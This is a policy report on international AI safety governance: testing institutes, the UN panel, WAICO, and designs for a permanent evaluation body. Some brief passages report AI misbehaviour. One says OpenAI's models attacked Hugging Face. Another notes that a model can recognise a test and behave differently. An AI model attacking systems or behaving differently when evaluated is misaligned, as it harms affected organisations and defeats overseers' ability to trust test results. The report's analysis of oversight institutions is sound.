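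The obstacles are at least as large. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The US would be agreeing to independent checks of its own companies a year after it asked two of them to withhold their models from AISI. China might accept the principle of human control, which is broad enough for almost any government to support, but refuse to let outsiders examine its models. The easiest way to get both countries to sign is to leave out any detail about testing.

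The UK is also postponing its own AI law because of these talks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through the G20 before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. This gives other governments time to influence the British approach, but if the talks fail in November 2027, the UK will have neither an agreement nor a law, and AISI will still depend on developers' consent.

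If the talks succeed, the UK would then hand the G20 presidency to South Korea, which is due to hold it in 2028. This order would help because the two countries organised the Seoul summit together and both belong to the Network. South Korea would know how the Compact was meant to be understood and would have its own institute to help carry it out. The G20 would still have no permanent staff to collect incident reports or arrange the checks, so the leaders in Manchester would need to name an organisation to do this work.

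The Swiss will hold their summit in Geneva five months before the British host the G20 in Manchester. The two hosts could divide the work, with the Swiss leading a discussion of principles among a wide group of countries and the British seeking signatures from the largest economies. Otherwise, governments may save their best offers for the G20, and the Geneva summit may produce only another general declaration.

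### Is rotation worth its costs?

Rotation has brought in more countries. The series went from 28 countries at Bletchley to an expected 90 or more in Paris, and India and the Emirates would have had much less influence over a forum that always met in Europe or the US. Hosts also put more effort into a summit they can show off. A president or prime minister who has invited other leaders wants something for them to announce, and that pressure helped produce the Seoul commitments. Velasco and colleagues worried that too many rules would weaken that pressure.

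Summit attendance has not brought new countries into the testing. The Network's membership has not changed since 2024, even though the summits have moved to new hosts. The first three hosts, the UK, South Korea and France, all have institutes in the Network, but the later hosts, India, Switzerland and the Emirates, do not. One simple explanation for some of the drift away from testing is that the officials who prepare the agenda no longer have close colleagues who test models professionally. Inviting each new host's technical staff to observe the Network's work would be an inexpensive remedy.

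Politics explains much of the rest. By the time of the Paris summit, the US had a new administration that was openly hostile to AI safety, and a permanent secretariat could not have forced Vice President Vance to discuss it. Mentions of the Hiroshima process also dwindled in G7 leaders' statements, even though the G7 is a much smaller and more stable group. A secretariat can put testing on the draft agenda every year, but governments can still remove it.

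Rotation is a more direct cause of lost follow-up. A new host gets credit for new announcements but very little for checking whether companies kept promises they made to a previous host. Nonprofits have taken on that job. METR kept maintaining its list of safety frameworks after the Paris deadline. Partnership on AI pledged in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments, and it planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

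Outside tracking is useful, and a nonprofit may be blunter than a government that wants companies to attend its summit. But a nonprofit can't require anyone to reply, and several of the companies it would check are members of Partnership on AI itself. The Swiss could do better. Before June 2027, Gianotti's team could ask every company that signed in Seoul for its current safety framework and evidence of its most recent outside tests. The team could then publish the answers, name the companies that didn't reply, and pass the file to the Emirates.

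## Have these arrangements produced any lasting international bodies?

No worldwide body has a lasting right to test frontier models before release. The arrangements that seem most likely to last review evidence published by others, while the institutes that test models depend on their own governments and on developers' consent. The EU AI Office comes closest to being a lasting body that can test models, but its powers cover only the EU market and mostly begin once a model is released there.

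### A test of durability

To last and stay useful, a body needs four things:

1. A mandate in law or treaty. A minister can close or redirect an office that an earlier minister set up by announcement. Undoing a law or treaty takes a formal decision, usually in public, which gives the body's defenders time to object.
2. Its own staff and budget. Someone has to do the work between meetings, and whoever pays them can influence it. Lawfare gives the example of the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75% of its annual budget from voluntary contributions. Donors can withdraw the money at any time, and critics accuse the organisation of trying too hard to please them.
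3. Assured access to what it must evaluate. Published papers are enough for a panel that reviews research. A tester needs the models, and AISI learned in September 2026 how quickly it could lose access that rested on goodwill.
4. Survival through a change of host or government. New leaders have little reason to protect their predecessors' projects. A body founded in 2026 can't yet have passed this part, however good its design.

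A body with a treaty and a budget could meet most of these conditions and last for decades without evaluating any models if it had no access to them. An institute with good access but no legal mandate might be closed after the next election, even if its work is excellent.

| Body | Mandate in law or treaty | Own staff and budget | Assured access | Survived a change of host or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
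| AISI and CAISI | Government decision | Own staff; money from a parent department | No | Yes, with new names |
| EU AI Office | Yes, the AI Act | Commission staff and money | Yes, mostly after release | Too early to judge |
| The Network | No | Neither | No | Yes |
| AI summits | No | Each host supplies its own | None needed | Yes, with less attention to testing |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Staff at AISI and a Canadian institute | Yes, to published research | Yes |
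| UN scientific panel | UN resolution | Existing UN resources and donations | Yes, to published research | Too early to judge |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN resolution | Existing UN resources and donations | None needed | Too early to judge |
| OECD reporting framework | No | OECD staff | Only to what companies report | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, awaiting ratifications | Planned | None stated | Too early to judge |

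### The bodies that test models

AISI is part of a British ministry and CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, so their governments could rename and redirect them without new legislation. Both also depend on their parent departments for money, but they have lasted. AISI kept testing after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and CAISI survived the change from President Biden to President Trump, though with a new duty to represent American interests abroad. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called AISI the only well-resourced institute of its kind.

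A government can keep testing models while bypassing its testing institute, as CAISI's recent history shows. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A month later, Trump's executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gave NIST a consulting role. In August, Tanner and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

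The EU AI Office is better protected because its powers are in the AI Act. EU lawmakers can change the Act only by passing amending legislation, as they did in 2026 to postpone its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August. The Office acts for 27 countries, so it is in a sense an international body, and it has a stronger right to examine models than any other body in the table. It has not yet shown that it can use that right against a developer that resists.

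The Network, which has ten members and no common fund, has continued despite a vacancy in its chair and a handover from the US to the UK. The summit series has hosts arranged until 2028. Both have lasted partly because they require so little of governments, and neither can obtain models for testing.

### How the International AI Safety Report outlasted its summit

The International AI Safety Report is the best example of a summit promise that led to continuing work. It reviews published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, but its writers don't test models.

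The governments at Bletchley agreed in November 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI through an independent international report. As host, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. According to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*, British officials first called it the State of the Science Report and later renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The report has since been renamed again.

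An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full report in January 2025 and presented it in Paris the following month. Shorter updates followed that autumn, and the second full report came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

#### Who writes it and who runs it

More than 100 independent experts contribute to the report, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Governments take part through an advisory panel, which the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes as made up of nominees from 30 countries, including the UK and others invited to the Bletchley summit, and representatives of international bodies such as the EU. Panel members advise Bengio and comment on drafts, but he and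 the writers decide what to change.

AISI has provided the secretariat from the start and now shares the work with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) lists eight secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, but doesn't give how much time they spend on the report. The British state owns the copyright.

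#### Why it continued

The Bletchley statement on testing did not require anyone to produce anything, but for the report, the UK gave a named person a defined job and staff. The staff worked at a permanent institute, so they remained when the officials who had organised the summit moved on.

The report is also hard to block because it needs little from developers or governments. Bengio's team can read published papers even if a developer refuses to give AISI access to a model. Governments don't have to agree on the text or sign it, so Bengio could present the report at the Paris summit in February 2025 even though the US and the UK declined to sign the summit's statement.

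Rotating the host probably helped here, although it has hurt follow-up on other promises. Each summit gave the report's writers a deadline and an audience of ministers, and a new host could welcome the report without having to pay for it. It is hard to tell from one case which of these advantages mattered most, but the most likely is the staff. The Seoul commitments also had a clear deadline, in Paris, but nobody at the summits was responsible for checking who had met it.

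The arrangement still depends heavily on one government, the UK's. No treaty obliges it to commission another edition, and a minister looking for savings could end AISI's part in it. Mila's staff would give Canada a head start if it wanted to take over. The UN now has its own scientific panel, with Bengio as one of its chairs, so a finance ministry might reasonably question supporting both.

The Safety Report concentrates on the risks of the most capable systems, while the UN panel also has to cover agriculture, education, culture and much else. Both can assess only what testers make public, and some of the most informative findings stay private. A reader of either report could therefore come away with an outdated idea of what the newest models can do.

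### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN bodies have a firmer mandate than the Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members adopted it by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The resolution is weaker than a treaty and creates no duties for AI companies, but no single host government can cancel it.

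#### How the UN chooses the panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends a list of 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. Governments may nominate candidates. The list must balance regions and genders and include people from countries at different levels of technological development.

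No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The limit stops the US and China, where most frontier developers are based, from filling the panel with their own experts. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures current. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The current co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

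#### What the panel has produced

Each year the panel writes a summary report that is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add briefs on particular subjects. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas, from AI science and security to human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel's central concern is that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

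The co-chairs of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work on evidence. In September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the panel issued its first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

#### The first Dialogue

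The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI governance. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part on equal terms, which no AI summit has offered. The US sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

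Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government without its own AI industry may see being left behind as a more immediate problem than a dangerous model in California. Because of this difference in priorities, testing will have to compete for attention at the UN, as it has at the summits.

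Some diplomats want the UN to work on the subject. Kenya, South Korea and the UK, all members of the Network, co-hosted a meeting in New York in February 2026 to prepare for the year. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants considered the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap, and warned against duplicating existing forums. It would be sensible for the Dialogue to draw on the Network's guidance, since its own meetings are far too short for participants to write any.

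#### Can either body test a model?

The resolution gives neither body a role in testing. It confines the panel's assessments to "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and gives it no right to request a model, a developer's records or a government's unpublished results. The panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could ask AISI to explain a published test, but it could not send its own people to repeat one. The Dialogue is for discussion, and its co-chairs summarize what participants said. Both mandates exclude military AI.

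Funding would be an obstacle even if governments agreed to widen the mandate. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Donors' names and contributions must be public, which is a useful protection because AI companies may be among the donors. This funding arrangement has, on a smaller scale, the weakness that Lawfare identified at the World Health Organization.

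#### How long they will last

The panel's members serve three-year terms. The Dialogue is less secure, because the resolution calls it annual but names venues for only two sessions, the second in New York in 2027. Participants at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more.

The General Assembly may decide the future of both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to their creation. Tanner and colleagues expected the review to coincide with the second Dialogue in May 2027, but the resolution schedules it for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under the resolution, the Dialogue's conclusions are an input to the review. The co-chairs in New York are also supposed to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those priorities could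 include comparable evaluation if enough governments ask for it.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD launched its reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, including how they test their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. Any developer can submit a report, so the framework has no members in the usual sense.

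The framework's staff work for the OECD, which has its own treaty and regular contributions from member governments, but the framework itself has no treaty behind it. It is unclear how much of the OECD's budget goes to the framework. The OECD could keep the website open for years with little money, so the greater danger is that companies will stop updating their answers.

The May 2026 version uses additional sources of data. Tanner and colleagues describe efforts to encourage wider use of the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents. The Paris Call signatories also wanted a common way to classify incidents, so they could adopt that system instead of inventing another.

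The framework is a weak check on developers. The OECD sees only what a company chooses to write and has no right to examine the model or the records behind its answers, so a developer can describe a careful testing process that it follows only some of the time. Comparing several companies' answers may still reveal that one has left out a kind of test that the others run.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

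The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would have the strongest founding document of any new body here, because that document is a treaty. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

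Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. SESEC's list of 37 has 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU country. Kenya is the only country on the list that also belongs to the Network.

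#### Whether it exists yet

The agreement has been signed but will not take effect until three countries ratify it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. No other ratification appears to be public. Three days after the vote, the ministry still described the organisation as in preparation. SESEC had reported that the organisation's leadership was undecided.

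Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, warned that such a low threshold could leave WAICO operating with only a handful of members. Every member has a seat on its Council, which needs two-thirds of members present to take decisions. The Council is supposed to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With only three members, two could meet and decide for the organisation. If all 38 joined, 26 would make a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision.

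#### Money and independence

WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale puts countries into classes that pay different amounts, with a separate class for the least developed. WAICO's Council can also take members' wealth into account. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

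WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes. It can earn income from projects too. These sources would make it less dependent on China, which proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters. But if WAICO ever evaluated models, it might be judging its donors' products, which would be a conflict of interest.

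#### What it would do about testing

Magliveras describes WAICO's functions as helping members build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, encouraging open-source development and coordinating policies for civilian AI. It may also align governance rules and technical standards, which could cover testing methods. None of these functions gives it a right to examine a model. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add an evaluation centre without rewriting the treaty, but they would then have to persuade developers to cooperate or test only models with published weights.

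At the UN telecommunications agency's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models. It invited organisations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. The initiative is closer to the Network's work than anything in WAICO's treaty, but so far it is only an invitation.

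Opinions differ on how seriously to take WAICO. Some participants at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, although SESEC lists 13. For a country with little computing power or training of its own, practical help may be more useful than testing guidelines. The members' first contributions and the choice of a head will be better evidence of WAICO's prospects than the number of signatures.

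### How much did the summits cause?

The AI summits led to fewer of these bodies than their timing suggests. The table separates the bodies that the summits started or clearly helped from those with other origins.

| Origin | Tests models or compares tests | Assesses published evidence or companies' reports | Works on AI policy and cooperation more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits started or helped it | AISI, CAISI, the Network | International AI Safety Report | None |
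| Other origins | EU AI Office | UN scientific panel, OECD reporting framework | UN Global Dialogue, WAICO |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, both before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley later that year. The UN panel and Dialogue came from the Global Digital Compact, which governments negotiated at the UN. SESEC traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in 2023, which emphasizes national sovereignty and sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. The summits did not start any of these projects, though they may have made leaders more interested in them.

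The summits were only partly responsible for the testing institutes. The British government had set up a taskforce on frontier AI months before Bletchley and turned it into AISI at the time of the summit, so some British testing would probably have gone ahead without the summit. Bletchley gave the new institute publicity and access to company leaders, and the US announced its own institute in the same week. The summits played a larger part in creating the Network, since governments agreed in Seoul to link their institutes.

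The Safety Report most clearly owes its existence to these arrangements. Without them, governments might eventually have commissioned something similar through the UN, but the General Assembly did not create its panel until August 2025, seven months after Bengio published his first full report.

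## What would a permanent international evaluation body need, and would states accept it?

A permanent international evaluation body would need a legal mandate, secure funding and assured access to models before release, and no existing body has all three. Governments would probably accept an organisation that compares their institutes' testing, because the Network already does some of this. They would be much slower to accept foreign inspectors. Neither the US nor China has offered to let an international body stop a release.

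### The main proposals

The leaders who demanded mandatory testing in September 2026 also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution. According to the text published by Finland's president, it would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc summarised "enable verification" as verifying compliance, but the leaders' wording is weaker, because an institution could enable verification by approving test methods and training inspectors while national institutes did the checking.

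Convening states would be the newest of the three tasks. When AISI warned in 2026 that Claude Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure, no organisation had the job of calling governments together to decide what to do. The leaders did not say who would set the thresholds, or what states should do after meeting.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators without a treaty, so he may intend the new body to work the same way.

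The most detailed scholarly proposal is for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, set it out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The agency would develop safety standards, monitor whether companies and governments followed them, and help countries share in AI research and its benefits. This sharing is partly meant to attract members, since a country with no frontier developer gains little from inspections alone. Over time the agency might also audit data centres. Under an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, an international organisation would instead certify whole countries and leave each government to supervise its own companies.

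Microsoft wants governments to align their domestic testing. On 8 December 2026 it published a five-step plan for US lawmakers (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining models" before release. The Paris Call, which Microsoft had signed a month earlier, does not require this. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and run joint exercises. They could then recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods were equivalent.

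The plan's executive summary asks governments to name national contact points for severe incidents, set up secure channels and rehearse together, but it does not propose a new international organisation. Microsoft would benefit from having to pass one test instead of ten, but so would every other developer, and the plan would also put Microsoft's own largest models under a legal duty.

### What four older bodies can teach

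#### Comparing laboratories: the International Bureau of Weights and Measures

Seventeen countries founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, under the Metre Convention of 1875. Since 1999, national measurement institutes have had an arrangement for recognising one another's calibration certificates. To earn recognition, an institute must take part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object or sample. It must also run a quality system and let experts from other institutes review what it claims it can measure. The Bureau publishes the comparisons and the accepted claims.

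The laboratories don't all have to get the same number. Each one reports a value and an uncertainty, and a common check asks whether the gap from a reference value is larger than the uncertainties allow:

E = |institute's value − reference value| ÷ √(institute's uncertainty² + reference uncertainty²)

Suppose several institutes test one model and agree on a reference score of 60%, give or take 4 points. Another institute, working independently, reports 52%, give or take 5. E, the gap divided by the combined uncertainty, is 8 ÷ √(5² + 4²), or about 1.25. A value above 1 means the stated uncertainties probably don't explain the gap, so the institute would have to find the cause before others relied on its results. If it had reported 56% with the same uncertainty, E would be about 0.6 and it wouldn't have to investigate.

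This is the closest precedent for what the Network's joint exercises began. The comparison with AI fails because a model's score depends on how well testers draw out its abilities, while a steel block's length is the same whatever effort a laboratory makes. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently. Physical standards change slowly, so a laboratory's good result stays informative for years, but an institute that did well on a 2025 chatbot may be unable to test a 2026 agent.

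#### Inspection rights: the IAEA

The IAEA, founded in 1957, can send inspectors into nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors examine records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

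Belfield answers three common criticisms of using the IAEA as a model for AI. Critics say that governments don't agree on the danger, and Belfield replies that evaluations would supply the missing evidence. Critics also object that software is intangible, but Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. Some consider the IAEA a failure, but Belfield points out that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

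The second reply is only partly convincing. An inspector can weigh uranium and know roughly how many bombs it could make. An inspection of a data centre can show that a large training run took place, but someone would still have to test the resulting model to find out what it can do.

Belfield also assumed that the frontier would advance in large jumps every one to two years, which would keep monitoring cheap. Anthropic's releases in 2026 came far more often than that. Some of them may share one large training run, so an agency could still count training runs, but it could not treat releases as rare events.

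The political difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is larger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries that agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the US and China, open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would need to inspect the US and China first, because most frontier developers are there. The IAEA is therefore little evidence that a leading power will accept intrusive inspection of the technology in which it leads.

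#### A president who rotates and staff who stay: the Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. An official from one of its members serves as president for two years and sets priorities. A permanent secretariat at the OECD in Paris maintains the standards and the review calendar when the presidency changes. The AI summits have no such secretariat. FATF has one without a treaty, and its members include both the US and China.

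FATF members review one another's laws and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat those countries with more caution, so a listing costs a country money even though FATF cannot fine it. A similar body for AI could check whether each government requires proper testing and whether its institute is competent, much as Trager and colleagues proposed.

The rotating presidency would transfer easily to AI, but the list would not. Almost every country has banks that need foreign partners, whereas few have a frontier developer. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A list could embarrass either country, but to do more than that, other governments would have to turn away models that their own companies want. Many seem unlikely to do so. Tanner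 and colleagues reported that many countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

#### Assessment without testing: the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research and takes no measurements of its own. Its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown. But the process is slow. The last full cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023.

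The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI already do work similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but without line-by-line approval by governments. They can inform governments about what testers know and where testers disagree. However, climate scientists can take satellite and thermometer readings without an oil company's permission, while much of the evidence about unreleased AI models belongs to their developers. An IPCC for AI could report that this evidence was missing but could not collect it.

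### The choices its founders would face

#### Who belongs

A body open to every UN member would have the widest legitimacy, and the September call asked for countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation. But most governments have no testers, and a vote of all members is a poor way to settle technical questions such as how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task. A small group of experienced institutes would work faster but would exclude most of the countries that use the models.

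The founders could separate membership from technical recognition. Any country could join, vote on the budget and receive public findings, but its institute's test results would be recognised only after the institute did well in comparisons with others, as happens with measurement laboratories. Kenya's institute, for example, could then qualify through its work without waiting for an invitation. The body would have to lend computing power to institutes that lack it, because otherwise the comparisons would partly measure national wealth.

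#### Who pays

Fixed contributions from members are safer than donations, but a budget can still depend too much on one country. A hypothetical body with 60 staff at 200,000 francs each and 8 million francs of computing would cost 20 million francs a year. If the largest member paid 22%, the highest share any country pays towards the regular UN budget, its departure would leave a gap of 4.4 million francs a year. With a cap of 10%, the gap would be 2 million, and a reserve of 2 million would cover it for a year while the other members found the money to replace it.

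Developers could pay fees as well. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from drug company fees, which are reliable because companies need approval to sell their medicines in the EU. Voluntary fees from AI developers would be much riskier, since a company could stop paying after a bad result. If governments set the fees by law and the money went into a common fund, no developer could choose its tester or punish it by withholding payment.

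#### What happens to secret results

Giving more institutes access to dangerous findings increases the risk of a leak. The body could reduce this risk by leaving the detailed transcripts with the institute that ran the test.

Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised suggested separating what companies should disclose to the public from what they should give only to institutions and evaluators. Applied to test results, this could produce three levels:

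- The public learns which version of a model the institute tested, what kinds of test it ran, and whether the model crossed a threshold.
- Member governments also receive a description of the danger and advice on how to protect themselves.
- Only the testers, the developer and a few cleared reviewers see working attacks or instructions for making a weapon.

A government that gets only the second level must trust a summary. It would have more reason to trust it if a reviewer from another member country had watched the test. Some states and companies might not accept even that. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. The convention still has no inspection system.

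#### How it gets unreleased models

An evaluation body can get access to models most quickly with the developer's consent, but that access is also the easiest to lose, as AISI found in September 2026. A law in the developer's home country would make access much more secure. If the US adopted the mandatory testing that Microsoft wants, American testers would be assured of access. Other countries would benefit only if a treaty obliged the US government to share the findings or admit testers from other member states.

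Members could also require developers to give the body access to any model they sell in those countries. A developer might ignore one small market but would be less willing to ignore a group that included the EU, Japan and the UK. This would give the body some influence over models a company wants to sell, but none over models it keeps for its own use.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had found that the country met the standards. The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain, so a small group of countries could run the scheme. Chips also go out of date within a few years, which makes stockpiling difficult.

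Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent it. The threat would help the US put pressure on other countries, and could persuade a new AI power to accept inspections. But it is hard to see how it would persuade the US itself, which is central to the supply chain and already has most of the computing power.

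#### How fast it works

International organisations are slow. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. A council of governments that met twice a year would meet too rarely to act on most models before their release.

Governments would not have to meet about each model if they agreed on thresholds in advance and let the staff decide which models to examine. Microsoft's proposal would help by reserving mandatory government tests for the models that define the frontier. The staff could work to a fixed deadline, say two weeks, and publish a list of what they had not managed to test. Several participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe preferred continuous assessment to a single check before release, since models and their uses keep changing.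 Continuous assessment would also make the deadline less restrictive, because an institute could finish a difficult test later and update its findings.

Writing the standards would still take time. A permanent staff might work faster than the Network did on its first guide, but it would not reduce disagreement among members about what counts as harm.

#### Whether a failed test can stop a release

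A single failed test should not automatically block a release, because most failures may be false alarms. Suppose developers plan to release 40 important models in a year, and two of them are too dangerous to release. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones, it will on average fail about two dangerous models and four acceptable ones.

| | Dangerous models | Acceptable models | Share of failures that are really dangerous |
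|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 38 | – |
| Fail one test | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| Fail a second, independent test | 1.62 | 0.38 | 81% |

About two-thirds of the models that failed the first test would be acceptable. A second test makes a failing result much more reliable, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two institutes that use the same tasks and the same automated judge could easily make the same mistakes, which is a reason not to standardise everything.

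A failed test could instead trigger a short pause and a second test by another institute. If the model failed again, its home government would have to say publicly, within a fixed period, what it would do. Microsoft wants governments to have legal authority for graduated measures, from more information, testing and safeguards to limits on computing power or stronger public control. Those decisions would stay with national governments. The international body could recommend a delay and convene its members, and any member could keep the model out of its own market.

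A public warning would not stop a determined government from letting its own developer release a model. An international veto would formally prohibit the release, but a government willing to override a public warning would probably also ignore a veto or leave the organisation. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later.

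### Would governments give up that much control?

Countries often accept outside scrutiny when they get something for it. Belfield counted 178 of the 193 UN members in the IAEA, which inspects its members but also helps them with nuclear energy, medicine and farming. An AI agency could offer training, computing power and early warnings. Countries without a frontier developer could easily accept this arrangement because they would have few models to inspect, but the US and China would give up the most and need the benefits least.

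National security makes states' reluctance more reasonable. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to an intelligence agency, and an international tester would learn about those flaws. Governments could exempt military models, as the UN did when it set up its scientific panel. The exemption would be hard to enforce, because a developer may supply nearly the same model to the armed forces and to the public.

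Some governments will worry more about who runs the body than about its powers. Its testers would come from the small group of people who have worked at AI companies, and Microsoft wants governments to bring in industry's expertise "from the start". The body could require staff to disclose their financial interests and to wait before taking a job at a company they had tested. These rules would shrink an already small pool of recruits, but without them governments might suspect that a lenient tester was hoping for a job at the company.

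Leading states could also dominate the body, as the UK and Singapore have dominated the Network's joint exercises. Blind comparisons would help, because each institute would submit its result before seeing the others' and so could not copy the leading states. Members could divide the work of writing tests and scoring rules so that each country has a real say in tests that concern its language or laws.

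### What the US and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the clearest written results. Each government issued its own statement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

The American text, from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), announces a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. The Chinese text has almost the same wording but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported the dialogue and the channel.

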